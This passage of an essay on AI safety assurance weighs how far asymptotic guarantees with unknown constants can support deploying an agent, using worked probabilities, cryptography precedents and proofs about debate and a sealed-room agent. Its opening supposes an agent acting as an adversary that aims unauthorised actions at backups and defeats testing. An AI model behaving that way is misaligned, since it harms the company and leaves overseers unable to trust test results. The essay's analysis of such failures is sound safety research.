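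Before running any tests, the researcher should ask whether an adversary could choose which cases go wrong. Cryptographers always assume so. If the agent or an outside attacker can aim every unauthorised action at the backups, the estimate of one serious loss in 10,000 no longer applies. If the agent is the adversary, tests may not be informative either.

If testing is informative, the researcher should measure the rate. The theorem's formula falls by a factor of about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in t. Suppose the observed rate is 3 per cent at a thousand decisions, 0.95 per cent at ten thousand and 0.3 per cent at a hundred thousand. This fits the formula with C close to 1. If the rate then levelled off at 0.3 per cent while the bound kept falling, one of the theorem's assumptions would be false for this agent. Measurement can therefore reveal a false assumption that work on the constant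 would not. The researcher must still extrapolate the rate from a hundred thousand decisions to a billion, with the same risks as extrapolating any scaling law.

Finally, a researcher can check whether changing the constant would change the decision. With C = 0.001, the company should expect at most 63 unauthorised actions, and with C = 1,000, at most 63 million. If it would use the agent in the first case but not in the second, the theorem doesn't settle the decision, and whoever argues for using the agent needs evidence about C. The conclusion that ML-KEM is safe from the present lattice attack passes this test, because an attack a trillion times faster would still need far more than 2⁹⁰⁰ operations. That conclusion might not hold if the attack had a better dependence on k, so it's worth changing the form of the hidden factor as well as its size.

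### Working out a discount

Sometimes nobody can estimate the crossover to within even a few powers of ten. Suppose a researcher believes it lies between 10³ and 10³⁰ steps, and considers each of the 27 factors of ten in that range equally likely to contain it. A run of 10⁹ steps covers the first 6, so the probability that the run has passed the crossover is 6/27, or about 22 per cent.

A run a thousand times longer would raise this only to 9/27, or 33 per cent. Evidence about the crossover can change it much more:

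| What the researcher learns | Probability that 10⁹ steps pass the crossover |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 22% |
| The crossover has not happened by 10⁶ steps | 12.5% |
| A better proof puts the crossover below 10¹² steps | 67% |
| A test at 10⁷ steps finds the predicted behaviour | 64% |
| The same test doesn't find it | 10% |

The last two rows assume that the test finds the predicted behaviour 90 per cent of the time if the crossover has happened and 10 per cent if it hasn't. Better evidence from either proof or experiment is worth far more here than extra running time.

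To use the 22 per cent, the researcher also needs an estimate of the risk without the theorem. Suppose the chance of a disaster after the run is 5 per cent if the guarantee doesn't apply and 0.1 per cent if it does. The combined estimate is about 3.9 per cent, so the theorem lowers the estimated risk by roughly a fifth. If the test at 10⁷ steps succeeds, the estimate falls to about 1.8 per cent. If the test hasn't been run and the theorem's assumptions have only an even chance of holding, the 22 per cent halves and the combined estimate rises from 3.9 to about 4.5 per cent.

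This calculation covers only what happens after the run. A system that passes the crossover at step 900 million has no protection from the theorem for the first nine tenths of a billion-step run. The guarantee covers at least nine tenths of the run only if the crossover comes by step 10⁸, and the probability of that is 5/27, or about 19 per cent.

The probability also depends heavily on the starting range. If the range extends to 10³⁰⁰, the probability falls from 22 per cent to 2 per cent. Constants of that size do occur, as the waiting time in Hutter's search algorithm shows. If the researcher gives equal probability to every number of steps up to 10³⁰, instead of to every power of ten, the probability is about 10⁻²¹. A prior over powers of ten is more sensible when even the order of magnitude is unknown, but it is still a choice. I would use the figure to see which evidence would change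 a decision, but I wouldn't put 22 per cent in a safety case as if it were a measurement.

### What asymptotic work is good for

Lattice cryptography owes a lot to an asymptotic theorem with a very large constant. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that solving random instances of learning with errors, which means recovering a secret from equations with small mistakes in them, is about as hard as solving the worst instances of certain lattice problems on a quantum computer. In 2016 Koblitz, Menezes and two colleagues calculated that the proof loses a factor of around 2⁵⁰⁰ at a realistic size, so it guarantees nothing about real keys. Regev and Daniele Micciancio had already argued in a 2009 survey that such a proof is useful because it gives assurance that the design has no fundamental flaw and helps cryptographers choose the right kind of random instance. Cryptographers then set key sizes by studying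 the best attacks.

A theorem can likewise rule out an AI design before anyone spends money on it. Negative results like this often need little discounting because they come with small examples. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent without help faces a large expected loss from its first action, so the claim that it will learn safely on its own is false whatever the hidden constant is.

Proofs also expose missing assumptions, so people can argue about whether they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that their proof about debate required the honest side to have an argument that stays sound when many of its steps are slightly doubtful. That condition would have been hard to guess from watching two models debate. Similarly, the guarantee for Cohen and colleagues' sealed-room agent requires the true model of its rewards to use less memory than dangerous alternative models.

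Researchers could also test the assumption by taking arguments that experts accept, introducing small errors into many steps at once, and measuring how often the conclusion changes. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team pairs its asymptotic guarantees with experiments for this reason. Such an experiment can be useful even if the theorem's constant is impractical, because the system would still need the assumption under a better proof.
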